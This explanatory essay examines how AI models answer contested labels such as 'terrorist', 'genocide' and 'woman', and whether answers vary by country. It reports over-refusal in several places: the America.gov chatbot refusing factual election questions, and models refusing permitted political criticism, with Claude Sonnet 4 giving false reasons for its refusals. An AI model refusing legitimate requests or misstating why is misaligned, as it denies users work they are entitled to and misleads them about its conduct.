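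Wikipedia's volunteer editors have a more flexible system. Their rules require published sources with a reputation for accuracy, and they judge a source's reliability for the particular claim, so they may accept a newspaper for an election result but not for the effects of a drug. They also keep a list of sources they have repeatedly argued about, with ratings and links to the arguments. In 2017, for example, they decided that the *Daily Mail* was generally unreliable. Under their style guide, editors should avoid labels such as "terrorist" unless reliable sources widely use them for the subject, and should then attribute the label in the text.

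Wikipedia's ratings depend on many editors arguing in public, sometimes for weeks, and those editors are disproportionately men from Europe and North America. An assistant has to answer in seconds, in a conversation that no editor will see. A developer could still publish its ratings with the reasons for them, as Wikipedia does, which would make the developer's power over institutions easier to challenge.

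The remaining option, which Fisher and colleagues call reasonable pluralism, is to show several definitions and let the user choose. They note that somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable, that long answers overload readers, and that equal treatment can make a weak position look as credible as a strong one. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism shouldn't have to choose between the CDC's wording and that of paediatricians. For words like "unemployed" and "planet", more than one definition passes the tests, and an answer can usually mention a second in one sentence.

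## How should an answer handle labels on which states and courts disagree?

Governments disagree about "terrorist", "genocide" and "woman" far more sharply than about "planet", often because a particular definition would embarrass an ally or help an opponent. An answer that uses one of these words can contain three claims that don't automatically follow from one another: a claim about legal status, such as whether a government has banned a group; a claim about facts, such as what the group did; and a moral judgement.

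### Why terrorism has no agreed definition

The League of Nations adopted a convention against terrorism in 1937, but it never came into force. UN members have been negotiating a comprehensive one since 2000. They agree on most of the conduct it should forbid but not on the exceptions. Some states want to exempt armed struggle against foreign occupation, but others think this exemption would excuse attacks on civilians. They also disagree about whether the convention should cover acts by a state's own armed forces.

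States have made treaties against particular acts, such as hijacking and taking hostages. The nearest thing to a general definition of terrorism is in the 1999 convention on financing it. That definition covers acts intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or put pressure on a government, but the convention uses it only to specify which acts people may not finance.

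National definitions of terrorism differ on points that decide cases. In Britain, serious damage to property can be terrorism if it is meant to influence the government or intimidate the public for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, as the government's *Proscribed terrorist groups or organisations* explains. In *R v Gul* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the British definition also covers insurgents who attack soldiers. One of the US definitions requires "noncombatant" targets, so a rebel army that fought only soldiers could be terrorist under British law but not under that definition.

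### What a designation does

A designation, the formal act of putting a group on a list, creates a legal status. The effects depend on whose list it is:

| List | Who decides | Main effects | Hamas | Hezbollah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign terrorist organisations | Secretary of state | Banks block funds, material support is a crime, foreign members can't enter | Listed in 1997 | Listed in 1997 |
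| UK proscribed organisations | Home secretary, with Parliament's approval | Membership and inviting support are crimes, with up to 14 years in prison | Military wing in 2001, all of it in 2021 | Parts in 2001 and 2008, all of it in 2019 |
| EU terrorist list | Member governments, unanimously | Asset freeze | Military wing in 2001, all of it in 2003 | Military wing in 2013 |
| UN list for Islamic State and al-Qaeda | Security Council committee, by consensus | Asset freeze, travel ban and arms embargo | Not listed | Not listed |

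The UN list covers only groups linked to Islamic State or al-Qaeda, so it does not include Hamas or Hezbollah. Their absence is not evidence that the UN has examined their conduct and cleared them.

The US list has a similar gap. Under the statute, which OpenJurist's *8 USC 1189* reproduces, a group's terrorism must threaten US nationals or US national security, so a group that massacres civilians but threatens neither doesn't qualify. The list does include six Mexican drug cartels and two other gangs, which the State Department added in February 2025. These groups kill many people, but mostly for money, so they would fit badly under the British definition, which requires an ideological cause of some kind.

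Once the United States has listed a group, the group must wait two years before it can ask the State Department to review the decision. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, criticises this delay and the limited role of the courts.

EU governments have to base a terrorist listing on a decision by a national authority, such as a prosecutor or a court. In 2014 the EU's General Court annulled Hamas's listing because the governments had relied on press and internet reports instead. Like the conviction of Greece's statistics chief, the ruling was about procedure, and the judges stressed that they had not assessed whether Hamas was a terrorist group. A higher court overturned the ruling in 2017.

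Governments in the table also disagree about whether a group's political and military wings are separate. Britain used to treat Hamas's wings as separate but decided in 2021 that the distinction was "artificial", although Hamas had not merged them that year. EU governments made the same distinction for Hezbollah in 2013, although Hezbollah denies that its wings are separate. Hezbollah has had ministers in Lebanon's government, so diplomats who want to deal with that government have a reason to keep the party off the list whatever the evidence shows. Norway stopped following the EU's list in 2006 because it thought doing so might hamper its work as a mediator.

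### A group that left the lists

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) grew out of the al-Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. When the US State Department designated al-Nusra in December 2012, it said the group had claimed nearly 600 attacks in about a year, more than 40 of them suicide attacks. Al-Nusra announced a break with al-Qaeda in 2016 and became part of HTS in 2017. In December 2024 HTS led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad, and its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became Syria's president.

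Governments then removed HTS from their lists one at a time, in a sequence that Abdulghany (2026), in *Delisting "Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham" and "al-Nusra" from UN Sanctions*, sets out up to the UN's decision:

| Date | Removal |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | US list of foreign terrorist organisations |
| October 2025 | UK list |
| December 2025 | Canadian list |
| February 2026 | UN list |
| August 2026 | The remaining US terrorism list |

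Baker McKenzie's *US Rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026) reports the last removal. For more than a year, HTS was off one American terrorism list but still on another, as a State Department spokesperson confirmed to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. During that time, answering "Does the US consider HTS a terrorist group?" with only "yes" or "no" would have been incorrect.

The governments' reasons concerned both HTS and their own interests. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio (2025), in *Revoking The Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation Of Hay'at Tahrir Al-Sham*, cited the group's announced dissolution and the new Syrian government's commitment to fight terrorism. Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis (2025), told Parliament that it was "no longer accurate" to treat HTS as another name for al-Qaeda. He added that removal would help Britain to fight Islamic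 State, reduce migration and get rid of Syria's chemical weapons. Those benefits are good reasons for a government to change a group's legal status, but they aren't evidence about what the group is like. China had serious reservations about the UN removal, mainly because Uyghur fighters had joined Syria's new army. Since the UN committee works by consensus, one member's objection can keep a group listed.

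The lists may also have been out of date for years. Abdulghany explains that the case for removing HTS rested on the group having cut ties with al-Qaeda after 2016, yet Britain declared HTS an alias of al-Qaeda in 2017. Either the break took longer than the group claimed, or the British listing was wrong about the group's ties from early on.

If a user asks whether HTS is a terrorist organisation, an assistant should say that it is no longer on the American, British, Canadian or UN lists, and that its predecessor, al-Nusra, carried out suicide bombings in 2012. The removals don't change that history, so the answer should not leave it out.

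### The Palestine Action case

Palestine Action is a British group that damages the property of companies it links to Israel's arms industry. In June 2025 its activists broke into an air force base and sprayed paint on two military planes. The home secretary, Yvette Cooper, banned the group under the Terrorism Act, and the ban took effect on 5 July. The High Court ruled the ban unlawful in February 2026, and the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in June. The Supreme Court heard another appeal in early November and has not yet ruled, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). As of December 2026 the ban is in force, and publicly supporting the group is a crime.

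Huda Ammori, the co-founder who brought the case, argues that only three of the group's 385 actions met the legal definition of terrorism. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) identifies the three as attacks on defence companies' premises that caused serious damage. The proportion is a weak argument by itself, because a group that held 382 rallies and blew up three trains would be terrorist by most people's standards. It matters much more that the three incidents qualified because of damage to property. But the judges also found that the group posed a real risk of injury to people, and rejected the description of it as non-violent.

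The courts have mostly had to decide whether Cooper used her power properly. The home secretary may ban a group that meets the definition but doesn't have to (Keenan and Smith, *Proscription, Proportion, and Palestine Action*, 2026). The High Court held that Cooper had departed from her own policy by counting the ban's usefulness to the police as a reason for it, and that the ban restricted free speech too much. The Supreme Court gave Ammori permission to appeal only on the policy question (The Jewish Chronicle, *Palestine Action founder allowed to appeal proscription in Supreme Court*, 2026), although Tobin (*UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court, some protesters arrested*, 2026) describes the challenge in November as also arguing that the ban was disproportionate. If Ammori wins on policy, the group will no longer be banned, but the three attacks will still have met the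 definition.

The Court of Appeal's ruling is also weaker evidence about the group than it looks. The judges gave Cooper's assessment of future risk a "wide margin of appreciation" because they considered her better placed to make it. That deference may be appropriate, but it means the court and the minister aren't two independent sources on how dangerous the group is.

If a user in Britain asks whether Palestine Action is a terrorist organisation, an assistant should first say that the group is banned and warn that expressing support for it can lead to arrest. Campaigners count about 4,200 arrests for showing support, according to Al-Monitor's *UK government defends Palestine Action ban in Supreme Court* (2026). The assistant should then describe what the group did, because many people will otherwise assume that a "terrorist organisation" carries out bombings.

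### The BBC's rule and a model answer

Under the BBC's editorial guidelines, journalists should not call anyone a terrorist without attributing the word. They should describe what happened and use specific words such as "bomber" or "gunman". After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, British ministers and Jewish organisations condemned this policy. The BBC correspondent John Simpson defended it, arguing that calling people terrorists means taking sides. The BBC kept the rule but stopped using "militants" as its default description of Hamas, and said it would refer to the British government's ban on the group where possible.

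The critics were right about "militant", which is no more neutral than "terrorist" and suggests something milder. They also accused the BBC of inconsistency, because it had more readily described attacks in Europe as terrorism. But the instruction to describe the act is good. "Gunmen shot hundreds of people at a music festival" gives an audience more information than "terrorists attacked Israel", and it doesn't depend on a definition of terrorism.

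Naming the government that uses the label is clearer than putting the label in quotation marks. The news agency story in Al-Monitor puts quotation marks around "terrorist" when it mentions the ban on Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation, so readers have to guess whether the marks indicate a legal term or the writer's doubt.

An assistant can do better than the BBC's rule by stating the conduct as plain fact and attributing only the status. Asked "Is Hamas a terrorist organisation?", it could answer:

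> Whether Hamas is legally a terrorist organisation depends on the country. The United States, Britain and the European Union list all of Hamas as one. Russia and Turkey don't, and it isn't on the UN's list. Hamas has deliberately killed civilians for decades, including in suicide bombings and in the attack it led on 7 October 2023, when about 1,200 people died, most of them civilians. That is terrorism by almost any definition. Hamas is also a political movement that won the 2006 Palestinian election and went on to govern Gaza. People disagree about whether armed resistance to Israel can be justified, but deliberately killing civilians is wrong even in a just cause.

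The order can depend on the user. Someone checking whether a bank transfer is legal needs very little beyond their own country's list.

### What the Genocide Convention requires

Genocide does have a treaty definition, which most states have accepted. Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, it consists of any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part:

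- killing members of the group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically
- imposing measures to prevent births
- forcibly transferring the group's children to another group.

Most disputes over whether to call something genocide are about intent. An army that kills 100,000 civilians out of indifference has committed terrible crimes, but not genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group. Leaders rarely write down such an intent, so judges usually have to infer it from a pattern of conduct. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) does so only if no other reasonable inference fits. In 2007 it found that Bosnian Serb forces committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995, when they killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. It did not reach that conclusion about the rest of the Bosnian war, in which far more people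 died.

The definition also omits political groups and social classes. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of perhaps 1.7 million Cambodians in the 1970s. In 2018 a UN-backed court convicted two of its leaders of genocide, but only for crimes against the Vietnamese and Cham minorities, and most of the victims belonged to neither group. The lack of a genocide label is therefore a poor guide to how bad something was.

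Official statements about genocide come from bodies with very different tasks:

| Body | What it decides | Usual standard | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ | Whether a state broke the Convention | Fully conclusive evidence | Binds the states in the case |
| Criminal court | Whether a person is guilty | Beyond reasonable doubt | Conviction |
| UN inquiry | What happened and how the law applies | Reasonable grounds | None that is binding |
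| Parliament | What position the country takes | None | Political, sometimes a national law |
| Scholars | Whether the events fit a definition | Ordinary standards of research | Evidence only |

Because the ICJ requires much stronger proof than a UN inquiry does, an inquiry could find genocide and the court could later decline to on the same evidence, without either being mistaken.

### The Armenians in 1915

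From 1915, the Ottoman authorities deported most of the empire's Armenians. By many estimates, around a million died in massacres and on forced marches into the Syrian desert. Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word "genocide" in 1944, cited their fate as an example.

More than 30 countries recognise the Armenian genocide. France did so by law in 2001, and Germany's parliament followed in 2016 and both houses of the US Congress in 2019. President Biden used the word in 2021, but President Trump's commemorative statement in April 2025 left it out again. Turkey accepts that many Armenians died but denies that the Ottoman government meant to destroy them, and blames war, disease and a relocation that went wrong. Its ally Azerbaijan takes the same view. The British government has long held that courts should decide the question.

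That position would postpone the answer indefinitely. The Convention came into force in 1951 and doesn't generally apply to earlier events, so no international court is likely to get the case. The European Court of Human Rights heard a related case, *Perinçek v Switzerland* (2015), and ruled that Switzerland had violated a Turkish politician's right to free speech by convicting him for denying the genocide. Some people cite this as a ruling that there was no genocide, but the judges said they didn't have to decide that.

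The date of the treaty matters to a state's legal responsibility but not to whether the word fits. A doctor can say that someone died of plague in 1348, although nobody identified the bacterium until 1894. Historians who have no connection with the Turkish state overwhelmingly judge that the Ottoman leaders intended to destroy the Armenians as a community. The list of countries that recognise the genocide mostly tracks relations with Turkey, a NATO member, and no discovery about 1915 explains why Washington changed its wording in 2021 and again in 2025. An assistant should answer "Yes", give the historians' reasons, and add that Turkey denies it. (Turkey has prosecuted people for using the word and Switzerland for rejecting it, so national law may complicate the answer.)

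### Gaza

Israel began its campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. By the end of November 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 Palestinians killed. In September 2025, a commission of inquiry appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that Israel had committed genocide. It found that Israel had carried out four of the five genocidal acts, all except the transfer of children, and inferred intent from Israeli leaders' statements and how Israel had conducted the campaign. The commission is independent and doesn't speak for the UN as a whole. Israel rejected the report as false and accused the commission of relying on Hamas. It says it was fighting Hamas in self-defence, warned civilians to leave and let in aid.

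South Africa brought a case against Israel at the ICJ in December 2023. In January 2024 the court ordered Israel to prevent acts of genocide, and many news reports said it had found a "plausible" genocide. Joan Donoghue, then the court's president, later explained that the judges had found only that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide. As of December 2026 the court has not ruled on whether Israel committed genocide.

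Those who find genocide point to officials' talk of cutting off all food and water, the restrictions on aid that followed, and destruction on a scale that they think no military aim could explain. Those who disagree reply that the aim of defeating Hamas and freeing the hostages is another reasonable explanation, which would be enough to defeat the claim at the ICJ. This reply isn't conclusive, because a government can pursue a military aim and also intend to destroy part of a population. In The Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar, Britain, France, Germany and others urged the court not to make the standard for inferring intent so strict that genocide becomes almost impossible to prove. If the court agrees, claims like South Africa's will become easier to prove.

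In August 2025 the International Association of Genocide Scholars adopted a resolution that Israel's actions met the legal definition. Of the members who voted, 86 per cent supported it, but only about 28 per cent of the membership took part. The low turnout makes the vote weak evidence of what scholars in general think. For now, an assistant could answer:

> No court has decided whether Israel committed genocide in Gaza. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that it did, and many genocide scholars and human rights organisations agree. Israel rejects this, and a case at the International Court of Justice is continuing. The main dispute is whether Israel intended to destroy Palestinians in Gaza as a group. There is much less doubt that Israeli forces killed tens of thousands of people, many of them children, and damaged or destroyed most of Gaza's buildings.

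### Who is legally a woman?

In *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), the five justices of the UK Supreme Court who heard the case ruled unanimously that "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 means a biological woman. The case concerned a Scottish law that set a target for women to hold half of the non-executive seats on public boards. The official guidance counted trans women who had a gender recognition certificate, which changes a person's legal sex. The justices reasoned that the Act would be incoherent if "woman" included them. For example, the Act's pregnancy protections apply to women, so a trans man with a certificate could lose them by becoming legally male.

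The UK Supreme Court said it wasn't its job to decide what "woman" means outside the Equality Act. The Act still protects trans people from discrimination, and a gender recognition certificate still changes a person's legal sex for some other purposes, such as marriage. So an answer that says "the UK Supreme Court ruled that trans women aren't women" is misleading unless it mentions the Act.

President Trump's executive order of 20 January 2025 directs US federal agencies to recognise two unchangeable sexes, and defines a female as a person who belongs, from conception, to the sex that produces the larger reproductive cell. The order governs what federal agencies do, including what they print on passports, but it can't change state laws or acts of Congress. It also presents its definition as "biological truth". Human reproduction does involve two kinds of cell, but using them to decide what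 a passport shows is a convention, and someone could accept the biology and still prefer a different convention.

Ireland uses a different definition. Its Gender Recognition Act 2015 lets adults change their legal gender by formal declaration, without a medical diagnosis, and a person whose certificate lists her gender as female is legally a woman for nearly all purposes. So a trans woman with an Irish certificate is legally a woman in Ireland, while a US federal agency would record her as male. In Scotland, a trans woman with a British certificate can marry as a woman but is a man under the Equality Act.

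If a user asks about a particular passport, job or public service, an assistant should give the rule that applies to it. But no court has authority over ordinary speech, so a legal rule can't answer a general question such as "Are trans women women?" The justices in *Nix v. Hedden* tried to report how people used the word "vegetable", but the British justices expressly declined to address the wider argument. People on both sides usually agree about a trans woman's anatomy at birth and how she lives now. They disagree about which of these should determine who is called a woman, and often about what would follow for prisons, sport and privacy. An assistant can explain that disagreement and give the facts relevant to each side, but it shouldn't cite a court or a president as having settled it.

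### When attribution becomes evasion

Critics of attribution argue that it lets a speaker avoid saying what everyone can see. In Rwanda in 1994, extremists killed at least half a million people, mostly Tutsi, in about a hundred days. That June, a US State Department spokeswoman would say only that "acts of genocide" had occurred, because officials feared that using the word "genocide" without qualification would oblige them to intervene. An international court did not convict anyone of genocide until September 1998, so an assistant that waited for a court ruling would have reported for four years that the matter was disputed.

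This objection is right when every serious definition gives the same result. Al-Qaeda is a terrorist organisation and the Holocaust was a genocide, and adding "according to the US government" would falsely suggest doubt. The objection is also right about questions of fact. Whether Hamas gunmen killed civilians is a matter of evidence, and so is whether Israeli bombs did. When the evidence is strong, an answer shouldn't present either as just one side's claim.

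The case for stating a label without attribution is weaker when informed people accept the facts and still disagree about the label. An assistant can judge this by looking at who disagrees. A denial by the accused state is almost no evidence of real doubt, because the state would probably deny the charge whether or not it was true. Doubts among lawyers and historians with no stake in the outcome are much stronger evidence. Hardly any of them still doubt that the Armenian genocide was a genocide. On Gaza, some independent specialists still think that nobody has proved intent, although the number who find genocide has grown. Attributing the label therefore still makes sense for Gaza, but an answer that also presented the deaths and destruction as claims by "critics of Israel" would be evasive.

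## Should the answer depend on the country the user is in?

Whether a shop may sell cannabis depends on where the shop is. An assistant can therefore give different answers in Toronto and Tokyo to "Can I sell this here?" without contradicting itself, because "here" makes these two different questions. The effect of cannabis on memory doesn't depend on the country, so if the assistant gives different answers about that, at least one of them is wrong.

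An answer is audience-invariant if its factual claims stay the same whatever the user's country, language or politics. Even an answer about the law can be audience-invariant if it names the place. "Licensed shops in Ontario may sell cannabis to adults, but selling it in Japan is a crime" is true for every reader. The user's location only helps the assistant decide which half to give.

Naming the place also protects users when the assistant guesses their location wrongly, as it may if they are travelling or their connection runs through another country. Someone in Toronto who reads "In Japan, no" will notice the mistake, which they would miss if the answer were only "No". The same method works for conventions that differ by place, such as the American and European thresholds for hypertension.

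### The Gulf of Mexico and Kashmir

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. Google Maps then began to show the new name to users in the United States, the old one to users in Mexico, and both to everyone else. Mexico sued Google, arguing that the order covers only the US continental shelf.

A map label has room for only a few words, but an assistant can write:

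> Most countries call it the Gulf of Mexico. The US government has called it the Gulf of America since 2025.

This is equally true in Houston and Veracruz. Repeating it to someone who only wants to know when snapper season opens would be tiresome, so the assistant can use whichever name the user did. If the user used neither, the assistant can use "Gulf of Mexico", which is more widely understood. A federal employee drafting a report needs "Gulf of America".

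Borders are harder because people on both sides think there is a right answer. An assistant can still separate who controls a place from who claims it. India and Pakistan each control part of Kashmir, and each claims territory that the other controls. An Indian and a Pakistani could both accept that sentence without changing their views on who should control the region.

### What governments require

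Some governments require speakers to use official definitions. In India, publishing a map of the country that differs from the Survey of India's, which shows all of Kashmir as Indian, can lead to up to six months in prison. The law's stated purpose is to protect India's territorial integrity and security. Google Maps shows the region's outer border as settled to users in India and as disputed to users elsewhere. An assistant could obey the law without endorsing India's claim by labelling the official map "Boundaries according to the Survey of India".

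China's rules cover much more. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "socialist core values" and must not generate content that incites separatism or the overthrow of the state. The stated aims include the healthy development of AI, national security and the public interest, in Digital Policy Alert's translation.

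The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), sets numerical thresholds for these duties. Providers must sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must also filter the data they keep. At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu were among the many organisations that drafted the standard.

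*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the standard's 2024 forerunner from National Technical Committee 260, includes some risks that would worry regulators anywhere, such as bias and leaks of personal information. But its translators note that it also has guidelines for answering questions about China's political system and history. A companion draft on training data, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, begins its list of risks with violations of socialist core values.

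The 2025 standard also limits refusals. A model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or meant to produce illegal content, and answer everything else, so a provider can't comply simply by having it refuse to discuss politics. Filtering the training data may have a more lasting effect than refusals, because a model that has no training data about an event can't flag the omission to the user. Developers elsewhere who download the model get the same gaps, although the Interim Measures don't apply to them.

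President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

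The order's reason is that "ideological biases or social agendas" make AI less accurate. Its best example is an image generator that was clearly inaccurate because it changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers. But the order also lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts it objects to building into models. Whether employers discriminate without meaning to is partly a question of fact, and a truth-seeking model should be able to report evidence that they do.

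The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into contract terms and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires after two years unless the office's director extends it. It is less political than the order. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that the word "woke" appears only in the order's title, though David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said the order was mainly aimed at diversity, equity and inclusion. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for putting the principles into its own contracts. Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves.

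Agencies may also ask a vendor whether it has changed its model to comply with another government's rules. That is a sensible question, and citizens of other countries could reasonably ask the same about changes made for the US government. The order doesn't regulate the assistants that the public uses, but a company may find it cheaper to train one model for all its customers than to train a separate one for the government.

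### The America.gov chatbot

On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Reporters soon found that the chatbot contradicted the president. It told the Associated Press that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the result of the 2020 election (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). It also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an order to rebrand the department as the Department of War.

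*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot began refusing "political questions", including whether Trump had been impeached, while he was still speaking at the launch. The next morning it told a reporter, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results," but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time Lotz wrote the article, she was getting the original answers again too.

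Nobody outside the project knows why. A former federal technology official told Lotz that the question might be close to what the model treats as too political, so that chance decides whether it answers. The two underlying models may also behave differently, and the site stores some answers for up to two hours. Another expert said that the site's guardrails could be steering answers towards what the president wants. The timing of the first refusals makes deliberate intervention plausible but doesn't prove it. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that even on the day of the refusals, the chatbot used official price data to reject Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

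Whatever the cause, the refusal wrongly treated a factual question as political. Congress counted the electoral votes and declared the winner in January 2021, so "Biden won" reports an official decision. Trump's own procurement order calls for truthful answers to factual questions, which favours the chatbot's first reply. The official record can also differ from the views of the people in office, as it did here, so "give the government's answer" isn't always a clear instruction.

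### Do models already apply other countries' laws?

The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions for Meta and is funded by Meta through a trust, looked for signs that AI answers vary by country. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, reports tests of ten models run that March. The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). In each place they picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and ran seven prompts five times for each target. They received 13,524 responses.

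Two of the prompts asked for political criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical poem. The models refused 34 per cent of these requests about the restrictive places and 14 per cent about the permissive ones, with up to 2,000 requests in each group. The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

The averages hide large differences between models:

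| Model | Refused, permissive places (%) | Refused, restrictive places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 59 |

Two Google models are at opposite ends on this measure, so company policy alone doesn't explain the gap. Training on the internet doesn't make the gap unavoidable either, since three of these models have almost none.

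Models sometimes gave false reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it couldn't make protest materials about any political leader, yet it produced all five flyers requested about Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused a flyer about the Thai king. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, so this citation isn't clear evidence that the law had an effect.

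Two results suggest that the models reacted more to how sensitive a subject seemed than to the law. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate although it protects political speech. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer about Turkey's president, although Turkey prosecutes people for insulting him. The Board says it can't identify the cause. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the AI companies it contacted did not immediately reply.

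The study measures refusals to write criticism, not which definitions or facts a model uses. It also can't show whether answers vary with the user's country, because every request came from the same one.

Other prompts asked for a yes or no on whether there were good reasons to protest against a government. Models refused to give an opinion 41 per cent of the time for both groups of places. But when they answered, they more often said no about the restrictive governments. In 133 of those 232 cases, their reasoning mentioned risk. Protesting is riskier in Riyadh than in London, so a warning would be useful. But people can have good reasons to protest even where it is dangerous, and a one-word "no" doesn't distinguish between the danger and a lack of good reasons.

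### Quality, leaders and language

Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) looked at informative answers in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*. In 2025 they asked eight free chatbots, in English and local languages, about 30 subjects in 15 countries, such as secularism in France and elections in Egypt. One group of experts wrote a short reference text on each subject, and a different group scored the chatbots from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone.

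Britain, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt averaged above 4.10 overall on a five-point scale, while Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico were at or just below 3.88. The researchers put the gap at roughly half a point, but part of it may be due to some experts marking more strictly than others. The experts' comments are more informative than the scores. Answers on French secularism often described the principle but left out the laws of 2004, 2010 and 2021 that people in France argue about. Egypt tied for the highest accuracy score even though its government restricts the press. The researchers credit decades of reporting by human rights groups and foreign journalists for the detailed answers on gay rights there.

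A model might also favour the country where its developer is based. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having four models rate world leaders and countries from 1 to 5 in March 2025. The Chinese model, DeepSeek, rated Xi Jinping higher than GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral did. But it rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi, and it gave Taiwan and Japan its best scores among the places tested. The French model, Mistral, did not particularly favour Macron.

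DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Its visible reasoning about Xi also mentioned a "highly sensitive topic" and the need to avoid commenting on domestic policies. So an English-language test can miss both a bias and the instructions that may have caused it.

Chang and colleagues then told models how favourably to view a leader and asked whether they agreed with false stories about that person. Models told to view the leader favourably agreed more with flattering stories. They may simply have been playing the role they were given, which weakens this evidence. All four models are also now out of date.

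The language of a question can also affect a model's moral judgements. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked six models in nine languages how acceptable acts such as bribery and tax evasion were. Ratings varied more between languages for scenarios that only hinted at an institution's failings than for private dilemmas involving no institution. When the scenario named the failing institution, the variation was not significantly greater than for the private dilemmas. Explicit context may therefore make answers more consistent, although the main planned comparison, between hinting and naming, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.086). Moral ratings also may not behave like factual claims.

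### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets rules for adapting ChatGPT to different countries. Localisation may affect language and tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". This extends the Model Spec's rule on objectivity across borders. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must state in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify additions.

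This is a good policy, but it has a large gap, because these promises cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, not chatbots that other companies build on its models. OpenAI's prohibitions on severe harms, such as persecution and mass surveillance, do apply everywhere. The line between tone and substance is also sometimes unclear. For example, "Gulf of America" could count as local vocabulary or as taking a side.

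Other developers' published principles are less specific about this problem. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should follow the evidence even where official bodies disagree, which is similar to OpenAI's rule on facts. According to the Oversight Board, Anthropic also trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and xAI aims to maximise the user's control. Neither aim determines what an assistant should do when a government orders information to be left out. The Board found it unclear how AI companies handle such conflicts. It wants them to disclose government requests that affect their models' output and to tell users which country's law has limited an answer.

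### Self-government or one answer for everyone?

One reason to follow each country's rules is that they are laws, and a company that ignores them may lose its licence or see its local staff arrested. Another reason is democratic. Germany bans Holocaust denial because its legislators decided that denial was dangerous there, and Germans could fairly object if a company in California chose which of their laws to follow. OpenAI (2025) appeals to this idea when it offers governments a ChatGPT "of, by, and for the needs of each particular country".

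A single worldwide answer isn't automatically neutral either. Much of the training text is in English, so the default may reflect what Americans find important. The missing French laws in Dragomir and colleagues' study show how more local knowledge could improve an answer for readers outside France too.

On the other side, a government isn't the same as its people. Saudis have never elected the government that restricts what they may say about it, so self-government is a poor argument for enforcing those restrictions. The people who most need an independent account of a government are often those who live under it. If Indians and Pakistanis each hear only their own government's account of Kashmir, they will find it harder to understand why the other side disagrees. Once a company has built a way to change what its AI presents as fact for one government, it will find it harder to tell the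 next one that this is impossible.

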